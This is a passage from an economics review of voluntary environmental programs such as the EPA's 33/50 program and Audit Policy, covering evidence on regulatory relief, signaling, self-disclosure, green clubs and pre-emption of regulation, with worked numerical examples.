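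Members had to file a plan for reducing their emissions, and more than 82 percent set specific targets, but nobody could enforce the plans or the targets. In return, the EPA offered some technical help and public recognition. Innes and Sam doubt that the recognition was worth much, since even a researcher had trouble finding out which firms had joined. The EPA called the program "enforcement neutral," meaning that firms that stayed out would attract no special scrutiny and members would receive "no relief from normal enforcement attention."

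Innes and Sam tested whether that was true by matching environmental records with financial data on publicly traded manufacturers that the EPA had invited to join in 1991. Their main sample covers 319 firms and 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. About half of these firms joined, compared with an eighth of all the firms invited, so the results describe large companies much better than small ones.

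They estimated four equations:

- The joining equation explains whether a firm joined in 1991 by its earlier inspections and enforcement actions, its releases, its size, its industry and conditions in the states where it operated.
- The pollution equation explains a firm's yearly releases of the targeted chemicals, weighted by toxicity.
- The inspection equation explains how often state and federal officials inspected each facility under the Clean Air Act.
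- The enforcement equation explains whether a facility faced an enforcement action under the same law in a given year. Such actions range from notices of violation to lawsuits and criminal charges.

To correct for the selection effect, Innes and Sam added a term to the pollution equation that measures how surprising each firm's decision to join or stay out was, given its observable traits. This term should capture any unobserved reasons for joining that also affect pollution. It was statistically significant, so the correction mattered. They tested for the same problem in inspections and enforcement actions, found no statistical evidence of it and made no correction. Such a test can miss a real selection effect, so the estimates of regulatory relief are more vulnerable to selection bias than the pollution estimate.

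### How much relief members received

In the fullest version of the joining equation, a firm that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was 12 percentage points more likely to join. Earlier inspections also made joining more likely, as did involvement in hazardous waste sites under the federal Superfund cleanup program. Selling directly to consumers made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that firms joined to win over green customers.

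Regulators inspected members considerably less after they joined than Innes and Sam's equations predict for similar non-members. Innes and Sam modeled both the number of inspections a facility received in a year and its chance of receiving any. The table gives the estimated effect of membership in percent, with an asterisk marking statistically significant results.

| Year | Number of inspections | Chance of any inspection | Chance of an enforcement action |
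|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | +2.5 | −0.9 | −31.2* |
| 1993 | −26.3* | −20.9* | −18.5 |
| 1994 | −16.4 | −21.0* | −16.7 |
| 1995 | −37.0* | −26.1* | −44.3* |

The estimate for 1995 can be either 37 or 26 percent because the two inspection columns measure different things. A facility that goes from three inspections a year to one has fewer inspections, but its chance of having at least one is still 100 percent. Both estimates exclude the effect of lower pollution, which Innes and Sam estimate reduced members' inspections by roughly another 6 percent.

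The drop in inspections does not appear in the raw counts. Between 1989–91 and 1992–95, the average number of inspections per facility rose by 0.032 a year for members and by 0.033 for outsiders. Innes and Sam attribute this to firm size. Regulators increased inspections during the Clinton administration and concentrated on larger firms. Members were larger, so their inspections should have risen more than outsiders' did, and the lack of a bigger increase implies that regulators inspected them less than they otherwise would have. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the 37 percent estimate depend on how well the model predicts how often large firms would have been inspected without the program.

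The raw share of members' facilities inspected at least once in a year, however, fell from 32.3 to 30.2 percent, while the outsiders' share rose from 25.4 to 28.2 percent. Members' facilities had been more likely to be inspected than outsiders', but most of that difference disappeared. Some of this could be a return to normal after a few years of unusually heavy inspection, and might have happened without any pledge.

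The raw rate of enforcement actions also rose less for members than for outsiders. It went from 5.2 to 7.5 percent of facilities a year for members and from 6.1 to 10.6 percent for outsiders. The difference between the two increases is not statistically significant, although the estimated effect in the full model is large.

The program probably did bring members lighter enforcement in practice, but how much lighter is uncertain. It is also unclear whether firms joined for that reason. They had to decide in 1991, after the EPA had told them to expect no relief and two years before inspections fell. Innes and Sam infer the motive from the kind of firm that joined.

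### Large firms or careless ones

In the two years before the 33/50 program, 42 percent of members had faced an enforcement action, compared with 10 percent of outsiders. Inspectors had visited the average member 13.5 times and the average outsider 2.6 times. These differences alone do not establish that the unenforceable pledge attracted companies with a lot to hide.

But members were also far larger. They averaged about 34,000 employees, compared with 5,000 for nonmembers, and released nearly eight times as much of the targeted chemicals. A company with more plants is more likely to face enforcement, even if each plant is as well run as anyone else's. Before the program, members' enforcement rate per facility was slightly lower than nonmembers', at 5.2 percent a year against 6.1 percent, though the difference was not statistically significant.

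The number of plants may explain most of the gap between members and outsiders. In Innes and Sam's data, members have about five plants each and outsiders have one or two. If each plant has a 5.2 percent chance of an enforcement action every year, a firm with five plants has about a 41 percent chance of at least one action in two years. For a firm with one plant and a yearly chance of 6.1 percent, the two-year figure is about 12 percent. The actual figures are 42 percent for members and 10 percent for outsiders. The calculation assumes that trouble at one plant is unrelated to trouble at another, which is probably not quite true of plants under the same management.

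The joining equation controls for a firm's releases and employment but not its number of facilities, so part of the 12-point effect of a past enforcement action could come from having more plants. Part could also reflect how hard the EPA recruited. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, note that the first firms invited, which were the largest polluters, received more outreach and made the most commitments.

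Studies of individual plants avoid the problem of counting plants, but their results are mixed. Vidovic and Khanna report that Gamper-Rabindran (2006) and Bi and Khanna (2009) found that plants with more inspections or penalties were more likely to participate. In Vidovic and Khanna's own sample, which covers only plants owned by member firms, regulatory pressure was generally a poor predictor of which plants participated, while a plant's total toxic releases were a good one.

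Past violations therefore give little reason to think that a member plant needed more or less oversight than a non-member plant. But members released most of the chemicals that the program was meant to reduce, so a regulator that inspected them less was reducing oversight where a lapse could do the most harm.

In Innes and Sam's sample, members had reduced their releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, while nonmembers had reduced theirs by 35.5 percent. Members on average had more left to cut, which does not support critics' suspicion that companies joined because they had already made most of the required cuts.

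### Whether joining reduced pollution

The relief would matter less if members polluted less because they had joined. Everyone agrees that releases of the 17 chemicals fell steeply in these years. Whether members' releases fell faster than outsiders' depends on which firms are in the comparison:

| Firms compared | Period | Members' reduction | Outsiders' reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting firms, EPA figures | 1990–96 | 59.3% | 42.9% |
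| Innes and Sam's sample, average firm | 1991–95 | 50.4% | 33.9% |
| All firms in Vidovic and Khanna's data | 1991–95 | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Publicly traded firms in Vidovic and Khanna's sample | 1991–95 | 42.4% | 43.6% |

After correcting for selection, Innes and Sam estimate that joining reduced members' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon (1999) estimated the effect at less than 19 percent. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, found no effect and concluded that the program may have attracted some of the most polluting firms, but that releases fell because of an independent trend.

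That trend is part of the disagreement. Innes and Sam say that Khanna and Damon left out time effects (changes that affect all firms in a given year), and that the program's effect disappeared when Vidovic and Khanna included them. But Innes and Sam also included time effects, studied a broader range of manufacturers, and found a larger effect than Khanna and Damon did. The choice of firms evidently matters, as the last two rows of the table also show.

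The unit of measurement may matter as much. Innes and Sam measured releases in pounds, and their time effects adjust for a change of the same number of pounds at every firm in a given year. But members started with much larger releases than outsiders, so the same percentage cut removes more pounds at a member. Suppose both groups had cut their releases by 34 percent from 1990 levels, as the average outsider in the sample did between 1991 and 1995. Releases would have fallen by about 0.30 million toxicity-weighted pounds per member and 0.04 million per outsider. In a plain comparison in pounds, the difference, about 30 percent of members' releases, would look like an effect of the program even if the program had done nothing. Innes and Sam's other controls may remove some of this distortion. Before any correction for selection, the average member in their sample cut its releases by 16.5 percentage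 points more than the average outsider. That is much closer to Khanna and Damon's estimate than to 45 percent.

The timing is also odd for a program meant to change how companies manage their pollution. Innes and Sam estimate that 70 to 85 percent of the whole effect came in 1992, the first full year. Companies can sometimes act that fast, but a sudden drop could also mean that some had planned their cuts before they signed. Most of the cut came before inspections fell in 1993, which fits a regulator that rewards cleaner firms and gives no sign that members relaxed as soon as they joined.

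In their 2011 study, Vidovic and Khanna compared plants within member firms. Of the 2,034 plants owned by 197 member firms, 126 also made their own commitments to the EPA. These plants cut their releases by 46.3 percent from 1991 to 1995, and the other plants by 42.8 percent. Once Vidovic and Khanna accounted for other differences, making a commitment had no detectable effect. They see this as evidence that voluntary programs without a reward or a threat are unlikely to work.

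The comparison leaves out much of what the program might have done, however. If a company's head office joined and then told all its plants to clean up, the plants that had not committed would have improved as well, and the comparison would show no effect. Vidovic and Khanna chose this design to remove incentives that work at the level of the firm, such as publicity. Relief from inspections probably worked at that level too. Innes and Sam measured it across all the facilities of member firms, so a plant that never signed anything could have received fewer inspections because its parent had joined. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether a company's membership reduced its pollution.

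McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, studied what plants did rather than how much they released. For about 12,000 plants from 1991 to 2013, they recorded whether each reported any source reduction (producing less waste) and any recycling, energy recovery or treatment of waste. To separate the program's effect from selection, they used the EPA's decision to invite about 600 of the largest polluters first. An early invitation made joining more likely, and they assume that it did not otherwise affect a plant's practices, after controlling for its parent company's 1990 emissions. That assumption is open to doubt, since companies singled out as the largest polluters may have felt pressure to act whether or not they joined.

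During the program, membership raised the likelihood that a plant would use these practices by 9 to 35 percent, depending on the practice. This suggests that joining changed something inside companies, but it can't settle the argument about emissions, because a plant counts as using a practice no matter how much waste it treats.

The practices also differed in how long they lasted. Eaton, a manufacturer that joined in 1991, planned to replace the chlorinated solvent it used to clean metal parts. The EPA preferred this kind of change, called source reduction. After the program ended in 1995, members' plants were no longer more likely than others to report source reduction, but they remained more likely to recycle, recover or treat their waste. They also shifted toward treatment, which the EPA ranked last. Treatment works only while a plant keeps running it properly, so a regulator that had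 relaxed its inspections because of these improvements would still have had to check that they continued.

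## Whether joining shows that a firm complies

The EPA could track the releases of firms in the 33/50 program through a public database. Regulators usually know much less about a firm. They can't watch managers maintain tanks, train staff or act on audit findings, so they may try to judge how careful a firm is by whether it joined a program.

### Joining as a signal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published a model of how people judge qualities they cannot observe directly. Employers in his model cannot tell which applicants are productive, but they can see who has a degree. If productive people find a degree easier to earn than less productive people do, employers can treat it as evidence of ability even if the courses taught nothing useful.

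Joining a pledge can distinguish careful firms from careless ones if only careful firms gain by joining. Suppose that lighter oversight is worth $30,000 a year to any firm, and that members have to admit outside auditors for a set number of days each year. An audit day costs a careful firm $1,000 and a careless one $3,000, because the careless firm has to correct more of what the auditors find. If the program requires 20 days, joining costs the careful firm $20,000 and the careless firm $60,000, so only the careful firm joins. Both join if it requires 5 days, and neither joins if it requires 40.

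Joining separates careful firms from careless ones only if the relief is worth enough to cover the careful firm's cost of joining but not the careless firm's. In the example, the relief must be worth between 10 and 30 audit days. If relief saves careless firms more than careful ones, as fewer inspections usually do, the pledge must be more demanding to keep careless firms out.

The size of the reward also depends on what the regulator believes. If inspectors ignore membership, careful firms have no reason to pay for 20 days of audits, so inspectors never see a group of members good enough to change their minds. If inspectors trust members, careful firms join and the trust is justified. Either situation can last. Even when membership does signal which firms are careful, those firms are paying to prove that they already were. The regulator learns nothing more about who is careful from audit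 days beyond the eleventh, so they are worth requiring only if they improve what firms do.

Firms can also signal low costs rather than care. In a model that the economist Vincenzo Denicolò published in 2008, a firm does more than the law requires to show the regulator that cleaner production is cheap. The regulator may then tighten the rule for the whole industry, which benefits the firm if its rivals would find the new rule more expensive to meet. Maxwell worried that firms would hide their low costs for fear of strict enforcement, but in this model a firm advertises them. An inspector can conclude that this firm finds it cheap to comply with one rule, but not that it is careful about the others.

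### What an inspector should believe about a member

Suppose 60 of 100 eligible firms are careful and 40 are careless. Inspectors find a violation on 10 percent of visits to careful firms and 60 percent of visits to careless ones. If they visit a firm picked at random, they have a 30 percent chance of finding a violation.

If half of the careful firms and half of the careless ones join, the members are 30 careful firms and 20 careless ones. An inspector who visits a member still has a 30 percent chance of finding a violation, so knowing that a firm is a member doesn't help the inspector predict one. But if 80 percent of the careful firms and 10 percent of the careless ones join, the members are 48 careful firms and 4 careless ones. Then 92 percent of members are careful, and the chance that a visit finds a violation falls to 14 percent.

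Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result:

odds that a member is careful = odds that any eligible firm is careful × (share of careful firms that join ÷ share of careless firms that join)

The starting odds that a firm is careful are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Careful firms are eight times as likely to join, so the odds for a member are 12 to 1. How much joining raises the odds depends only on the ratio of the two joining rates, so a program that attracts 8 percent of careful firms and 1 percent of careless ones is just as informative about its members as one that attracts 80 and 10 percent.

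Inspectors usually know something about a firm already, because most of them can look up its record. Suppose that 90 percent of firms with clean records are careful, compared with 20 percent of firms with poor records, and that in both groups careful firms are eight times as likely to join as careless ones. Joining then lowers the expected chance of a violation from 15 to 11 percent for a firm with a clean record, and from 50 to 27 percent for a firm with a poor one. Joining should therefore change an inspector's estimate more for firms with poor records, even though it is an equally reliable signal in both groups. The inspector should still visit a member with a poor record more often than an outsider with a clean one.

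### Why easy entry removes the information

Sponsors of voluntary programs usually want many members, and the quickest way to attract them is to require less of them. If the program in the earlier example cut its requirement from 20 audit days to 5, its membership would grow from 60 firms to 100. But the chance of finding a violation on a visit to a member would rise from 10 to 30 percent, no better than for a firm picked at random. A sponsor that measured success by counting members would miss this rise in violations.

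In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short argue that people often mistake joining for evidence that a firm complies. Joining is a reliable signal only if it is too difficult for careless firms, and regulators work hard to make it easy. The EPA advertised WasteWise, its waste reduction program, as "free, voluntary, flexible" and told firms they could decide how much time and money to invest. A company could join by filling in a short online form and then do nothing.

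Inspectors may also find it hard to tell a demanding program from an easy one. In *Greener and cleaner?*, Darnall and Carmin (2005) examined the design of American voluntary environmental programs and found four types that differed in rigor. There was little information to distinguish the types, so Darnall and Carmin warn that a lax program can seem to require as much as a strict one. This also hurts strict programs, because an inspector who can't tell the two apart has to discount every certificate.

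Most programs seem to have been lax. According to Toffel and Short, a 2008 study by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides found that the vast majority lacked even rudimentary monitoring and performance standards. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade-press report on the same research, says that the researchers covered more than 30,000 firms and found that members did worse than nonmembers. Toffel and Short quote a milder conclusion, that members did not improve their performance relative to nonmembers. One would expect either result if most programs let anyone in and checked little afterwards.

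Who sponsors a program is a rough clue to how strict it is. *Institutional design of ecolabels* (2020) compared the rules of 189 labels for environmentally friendly products, including their performance standards and monitoring. Industry-sponsored labels had the weakest rules, government labels had stronger ones, and labels sponsored by independent bodies had the strongest.

### The EPA's Audit Policy as a harder test

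Under the EPA's Audit Policy, which began in December 1995, a facility had to meet several conditions to have the punitive part of a fine fully waived (Stafford 2007, *Should You Turn Yourself In?*). It had to find the violation through an audit or another systematic check of its own, not through legally required monitoring. It had to report the violation within 21 days of finding it, before regulators announced an inspection, and normally had to correct it within 60 days. It also had to take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the EPA. Repeat violations did not qualify, and this rule also covered the parent company's other facilities over the previous five years. A facility that met every condition except systematic discovery could still have 75 percent of the punitive part waived.

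Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Toffel and Short think disclosure demands more of a firm than most signals do, because the firm has to run an internal audit system and draw the regulator's attention by admitting that it broke the law. A firm that could not withstand a closer look might not want to take that risk.

Firms could not count on fewer inspections in return. In 1997 the EPA wrote that it might make a facility known to audit itself a lower priority for inspection, but that it would make that decision itself. It said publicly that auditing did not replace inspections.

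### What firms disclosed

The cost of disclosing a violation depends on the violation. Pfaff and colleagues compared about 3,400 violations that firms disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations and 17 percent of those the EPA found. The most common disclosed violation, at 58 percent, was failure to give local authorities the required notice of hazardous substances on a firm's site. The average fine per disclosed violation was $5,674 before any waiver, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases.

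One of the explanations that Pfaff and colleagues consider requires no dishonesty, only the fact that the EPA still collects whatever the firm saved by breaking the rule. Let F be the full fine, x the share that the EPA would waive, and p the chance that it would have found the violation anyway. A firm that discloses pays (1 − x)F, and a firm that keeps quiet expects to pay pF. Disclosure is cheaper if

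x > 1 − p

If the EPA has a 10 percent chance of finding the violation, the firm gains from disclosing only if the agency would waive more than 90 percent of the fine. A waiver that large is realistic for a missing report, because a firm saves very little by not filing it and nearly all of the fine is punitive. In the GTE case, 98 percent of the fine was punitive. A firm that has put off buying pollution controls may have saved a great deal, and it would have to hand over those savings even if it disclosed.

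Careful and careless firms therefore both have reason to disclose paperwork violations and keep quiet about expensive ones. Admitting to a missing form is also easy for both, so in Spence's terms it is a poor signal. Any information a disclosure carries probably comes from the audit system behind it, which the regulator can't observe directly. Some firms may also have run good audits, corrected what they found and told nobody, and so look like any other firm that hasn't joined.

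According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the EPA announced two initiatives in August 2008 that it hoped would bring in more reports of violations that caused actual harm. One encouraged companies to audit facilities they had recently acquired. This is sensible because a new owner can blame the previous one for violations and has less to lose by reporting them.

### Which firms disclosed

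Firms were more likely to report their own violations when they thought they might be caught. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Stafford similarly found that facilities handling hazardous waste were less likely to disclose violations if inspectors had not visited them for five years.

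The EPA sometimes applied this pressure on purpose. In a letter quoted in the 2007 draft of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, it told small steel mills that disclosure was "a unique opportunity" to comply before the EPA and the states began to inspect such mills more often.

Regulators tend to inspect firms with bad records more often, so careless firms face more pressure to disclose. This lowers the ratio of careful to careless firms among those that disclose, which makes a disclosure harder to interpret. To find out what a disclosure reveals, researchers have to compare firms that were under similar pressure.

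### Whether firms that disclosed had fewer accidents

Toffel and Short made such a comparison in the 2008 version of their study, using facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They matched each facility that disclosed with facilities in the same industry that had not disclosed and had exactly the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They excluded disclosers without an exact match. Matches are harder to find for facilities with long or unusual records, so the sample probably includes too few of the worst offenders.

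Toffel and Short then followed each facility from two years before the disclosure to five years after it, and compared the changes at disclosers with those at their matches. They measured performance by counting accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured or leaking tanks. Audits could plausibly prevent some of these releases. A New Jersey regulator gave them the example of the barriers required around storage tanks, which contain a spill only if someone maintains them.

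The table gives the estimated change after disclosure, relative to matched facilities that did not disclose. An asterisk marks statistically significant results. A clean record means no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before.

| Facilities that disclosed | Accidental releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20%* | −17%* |
| Clean record | −23%* | −23%* |
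| Poor record | −7% | No detectable change |

For all disclosers together, accidents fell by about 0.35 releases a year, at facilities that had averaged 1.7. The 17 percent cut in inspections was small in practice, about one fewer visit every nine years, because facilities in the inspection sample averaged only 0.64 inspections a year.

Accidents and inspections fell over the same period, so there is no sign that facilities with clean records took less care because inspectors came less often. This is some of the better evidence against moral hazard, but it concerns accidents, which firms have their own reasons to prevent. A firm that saves money by deliberately breaking a rule might respond differently to fewer inspections.

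The difference between facilities with clean records and those with poor records is less certain for accidents than for inspections. For accidents, it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and facilities with poor records may have improved by too little for the study to detect. The abstract of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, as published in 2011, does not mention the difference. It reports that disclosers in general improved their compliance and environmental performance, and concludes that the lighter enforcement they received appears to have been warranted.

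A better compliance record is weaker evidence of improvement than a drop in reported accidents. Regulators record a violation only when they find one, and inspectors might go easier on a firm that has cooperated, according to the 2007 draft. Accident counts are also imperfect, because facilities report their own accidental releases. But better audits would probably lead a facility to notice and report more accidents, which would make the estimated improvement too small.

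### What disclosure added to the record

If the 2008 results are right, disclosure helped the regulator mainly by identifying the best facilities among those with clean records, which were already known to be fairly good risks. It did not help identify facilities with poor records that were about to improve, where a reliable signal would have taught an inspector the most. By Bayes' rule, this implies that among facilities with clean records, careful firms must have been more likely to disclose than careless ones, while among those with poor records, both must have been about equally likely to disclose.

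Toffel and Short could not tell whether the facilities with poor records were faking or lacked the skill to audit themselves well. A regulator might keep out the fakers with a stricter pledge, but would need to help the others or supervise them more closely.

It is also unclear whether self-auditing made facilities safer or whether safer facilities chose to audit. *Standardization and the Impacts of Voluntary Program Participation* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2015) found that facilities that audited themselves complied better, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for characteristics of the parent firm. Other studies it reviews had mixed results. One found better compliance with air pollution rules at companies with audit programs, and another found no lasting effect among hazardous waste producers in Michigan. An agency deciding whether to promote auditing needs to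 know which explanation is correct, but an inspector can use disclosures to decide where to go next either way, because they predict fewer accidents.

### How inspectors interpreted a disclosure

Toffel and Short conclude that regulators were good at interpreting disclosures, since they relaxed inspections only at the facilities that improved. They also raise the possibility that inspectors read the disclosures as confirming what they already thought of each firm, as people tend to do with ambiguous information. An inspector might have seen disclosure as a sign of good faith from a trusted firm but as more proof of trouble from a distrusted one.

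The pattern in the table fits both explanations. The comparison is between facilities with matching records, so inspectors did respond to the disclosure itself. But if the disclosers that improved were the ones with clean records, inspectors who followed their prejudices would have made the same choices as inspectors who judged each case well. A better test would be whether inspectors noticed when facilities with poor records improved after disclosing.

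A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to see disclosures as a "red flag" that called for more scrutiny. One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed, but another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others. These were informal conversations with a handful of people, and the overall fall in inspections suggests that the suspicious view did not dominate. Still, a firm could not know how an inspector would view its disclosure, and that uncertainty may have discouraged disclosure by careful firms with good reputations to protect.

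Stafford reached a different result on who received the relief. She studied about 631,000 facilities subject to hazardous waste rules, 325 of which disclosed a violation of some environmental law in 2001, and checked whether inspectors visited them in 2002. Facilities that expect an inspection are more likely to disclose, so simply comparing disclosers with other facilities would be misleading. She therefore used state laws that protect disclosers from civil penalties. These laws encourage disclosure but should not affect where inspectors go.

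On average, a disclosure reduced the chance of an inspection the following year by about four-fifths. The chance fell from 1.57 to 0.12 percent for a typical facility with no violations in the previous five years, and from 15.33 to 0.08 percent for one with at least one violation. Facilities with poor records thus received far more relief, whereas Toffel and Short found no detectable relief for them.

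The two studies cover different laws and periods, and they define a poor record differently, so both could be right. However, the size of Stafford's estimate is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. The estimate implies that regulators almost stopped visiting known violators because those facilities had disclosed something, often a paperwork error. It is also based on only 325 disclosers and depends heavily on the correction for which facilities chose to disclose.

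Inspectors would produce the pattern Stafford found if they considered disclosure an equally reliable sign of care at every facility, because a disclosure would then change their minds most about facilities with poor records. But Toffel and Short found no reliable drop in accidents at those facilities. Stafford warns that firms could exploit such relief with minor "red herring" disclosures, but adds that few were in a position to do so. Only about 5 in every 10,000 hazardous waste facilities disclosed a violation in 2001, while inspectors had not visited almost 90 percent of all such facilities in the previous five years.

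## Benefits for members only and benefits for the whole industry

A regulator can reserve lighter oversight for members, but if a pledge heads off a new law, every firm in the industry benefits, including firms that did nothing to prevent the law. The two rewards give firms different reasons to join and can attract different members.

### Clubs and shared reputations

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) applied the economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory of club goods, which only members can enjoy, to voluntary environmental programs. They argue that a firm joins a program, rather than taking the same steps alone and keeping the savings, because members can use the program's name. Neighbors, customers and regulators can't see most of what a firm does about pollution, so a name they trust is useful to them and valuable to the firm.

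A private program can't grant regulatory relief, but its reputation may influence the regulators who can. Potoski and Prakash interviewed nine American regulators about ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and all nine saw certification as a sign of some commitment. One called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" among programs of its kind, but he thought very few regulators would give certified facilities "an auto pass".

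The reputation and regulatory relief that members gain both lose value as more firms join. Membership no longer distinguishes a firm once every firm has joined. Relief shrinks because the regulator has a limited number of visits, and fewer outsiders remain to receive the ones that members are spared. Suppose the regulator can make 50 visits a year to 100 firms. If 50 firms join and it visits each member an average of 0.2 times a year, it has 40 visits left for the 50 outsiders. If 90 firms join, visiting each outsider once takes only 10 visits. If the regulator still makes all 50 visits, the average for members rises to 0.44, close to the 0.5 that every firm would face without the program.

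### How lax members spoil a club

van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, turned the idea into a formal model. Firms can make a product conventionally or in a greener way. Buyers can't tell the difference, so a firm earns a higher price for greener production only if a club vouches for it. The club sets a standard, θ. Buyers pay a premium of f(θ) for products that meet it, meeting it costs a firm αθ, and each of the n members pays a share c(n) of the club's running costs. A member's gain is therefore

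f(θ) − αθ − c(n)

Each member's share of the costs, c(n), falls at first as more members split the fixed costs, then rises because a large club is harder to manage and monitor. If the club has to admit everyone who applies, firms keep joining until there is no gain from doing so. The club tends to become too large because firms ignore the costs they add for existing members when they join, but buyers also ignore the benefit that cleaner production brings to everyone else, which tends to make the club too small.

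The club's size and standard also depend on the sponsor's aims. An industry association that wants the largest gain per member chooses a small club with a modest standard. An environmental group that wants the largest total improvement chooses a stricter standard and a bigger club. A government that cannot limit entry or use taxes and subsidies ends up with the same club as the environmental group.

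So far the model assumes that members keep their promises. Suppose instead that the club catches a cheating member with probability q each year and expels it for good. Let d be the weight a firm gives to next year's money relative to this year's. A member then keeps its pledge only if

yearly gain from membership ≥ (1 − d)(1 − q)/q × yearly cost of keeping the pledge

If keeping the pledge costs 10 a year, d is 0.9 and the club catches 20 percent of cheats, membership has to be worth at least 4 a year after all costs to deter cheating. If the club catches only 5 percent, membership has to be worth at least 19. The firm in the earlier example could save 40 a year by no longer complying, so a 10 percent chance of expulsion would deter it only if membership were worth at least 36 a year, not 4.

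Easy entry makes this worse because crowding reduces the gain that deters members from cheating. In the model, if buyers can see expulsions, firms stop joining once one more member would lead members to cheat, because buyers would then abandon the club. If buyers can't see expulsions, firms keep joining past that point, and buyers who foresee the cheating ignore the label unless the club catches every cheat. A sponsor therefore has good reason to publicize its expulsions, even though they are embarrassing. A regulator that runs its own program is in a better position than a buyer because it knows which firms it has expelled and can withdraw their regulatory relief itself.

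### Heading off a law

The chance to pre-empt a law gives firms a reason to act even if doing so doesn't improve their reputation. In Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli's 1998 model, a regulator bargains with one firm that may otherwise face a law. If the law would cost the firm 30 and has a 50 percent chance of passing, the firm will accept any pledge that costs it up to 15. The regulator may accept too, because a guaranteed improvement now can be better than a 50 percent chance of a larger one. How much the firm has to promise depends on how likely the law is and which side bargains better.

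In a model published in 2000, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett treated the threat of regulation as coming from the public rather than a regulator. Citizens who want a law have to organize and lobby for it, which is expensive, so an industry can prevent a campaign by cleaning up just enough that campaigning is no longer worthwhile. When they tested the idea, they found that toxic releases fell faster in states where conservation groups had more members, as one would expect if firms there had more reason to fear a law. But those states may differ in other ways, such as how closely local people watch their factories.

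The only firm in an industry gets the whole benefit of preventing a law. In an industry with many firms, each would rather let the others prevent it. Suppose there are ten firms, and legislators will drop a law if at least six of them sign a pledge. The law would cost each firm 30, and the pledge costs each signer 12. If the law passes anyway, a firm that signed pays for both the pledge and the law.

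| Other firms that sign | Cost if this firm signs | Cost if it stays out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 42 | 30 | Stay out |
| 5 | 12 | 30 | Sign |
| 6 to 9 | 12 | 0 | Stay out |

If exactly six firms sign, no firm gains by changing its decision. A signer that left would bring the law back and raise its own cost from 12 to 30, while the four outsiders already pay nothing. The same is true if no firm signs, because a lone signer would pay 42 instead of 30. No other number of signers is stable. With seven or more, any one of them can leave without bringing the law back, and with one to five, each is paying for a pledge that doesn't prevent the law.

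The industry pays 72 in the first outcome and 300 in the second, and nothing in the example makes the better outcome more likely. A trade association can help by collecting promises that bind no firm until six have signed, but it can't easily make the four outsiders pay.

In this example, a regulator can't conclude from the list of signers that they are the better firms. Suppose five of the ten firms are careful and can meet the pledge for 4, while the other five are careless and have to spend 20. Both figures are below 30, so either type will sign if its signature is the one that stops the law. A stable group of six can therefore include five firms of either type and one of the other. If the law would cost careful firms only 3, because they nearly comply already, none of them would sign. The five careless firms couldn't reach six signatures, so nobody would sign and the law would pass. If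 five signatures were enough, the careless firms could stop the law by themselves, and all the signers would be firms that the law was aimed at.

Regulatory relief can change the result because only members receive it. If each member also received relief worth 13, a firm would be better off signing in every row of the table, so all ten would join. Relief worth 8 would leave the same two stable outcomes as before. A large enough benefit for members therefore gets firms to sign, but it doesn't ensure that they do what they promised.

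### Targets for a whole industry

The ten-firm example takes the number of signatures needed as given, but Na Li Dawson and Kathleen Segerson modeled how such a number might arise. In their model, a regulator threatens an industry with a pollution tax unless total emissions fall to a target, and lets the firms decide who makes the cuts. *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007) presents a simplified version with identical firms. The industry can always meet the target, but usually only some firms join and the rest free ride.

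Members make the whole cut themselves, so the agreement forms only if enough of them share the burden to leave each no worse off than under the tax. In the simplified version, if the regulator wants to reduce the industry's emissions by a fraction r, the smallest share of firms that can manage this is

√(r / (2 − r))

When the target is a 20 percent cut in the industry's emissions, one third of the firms join and cut theirs by 60 percent each, while the others do nothing. Members accept this because the tax would also have been expensive. Each firm would have cut its emissions by only 20 percent but paid tax on the remaining 80 percent. The arrangement still wastes money, because in this model the cost of a cut rises with the square of its size. Having one third of the firms cut 60 percent costs three times as much in total as having all of them cut 20 percent.

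McEvoy and Stranlund add that somebody has to check whether members keep the agreement. If members pay for the checking, fewer agreements are worth making, but those that do form need more members to share the cost. They also tested the common claim that voluntary agreements are cheaper to enforce than taxes, and found it true in their model only if the agreement's enforcer can monitor firms better or punish them more severely than the government can.

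### Threats that may come to nothing

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show that voluntary action may fall as a law becomes more likely. In their model, an environmental group decides whether to campaign for a law, and the industry can discourage a campaign by cutting pollution first. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the law would require a cut of 50 units, a cut of z units costs the industry z²/10, and the cost of a campaign to the group equals the value it places on cutting 6 units of pollution.

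| Chance that the law passes | Cut needed to stop the campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No cut needed |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 50 | Cut 20 |
| 40% | 35 | 122.5 | 100 | Take the risk |
| 80% | 42.5 | about 181 | 200 | Cut 42.5 |

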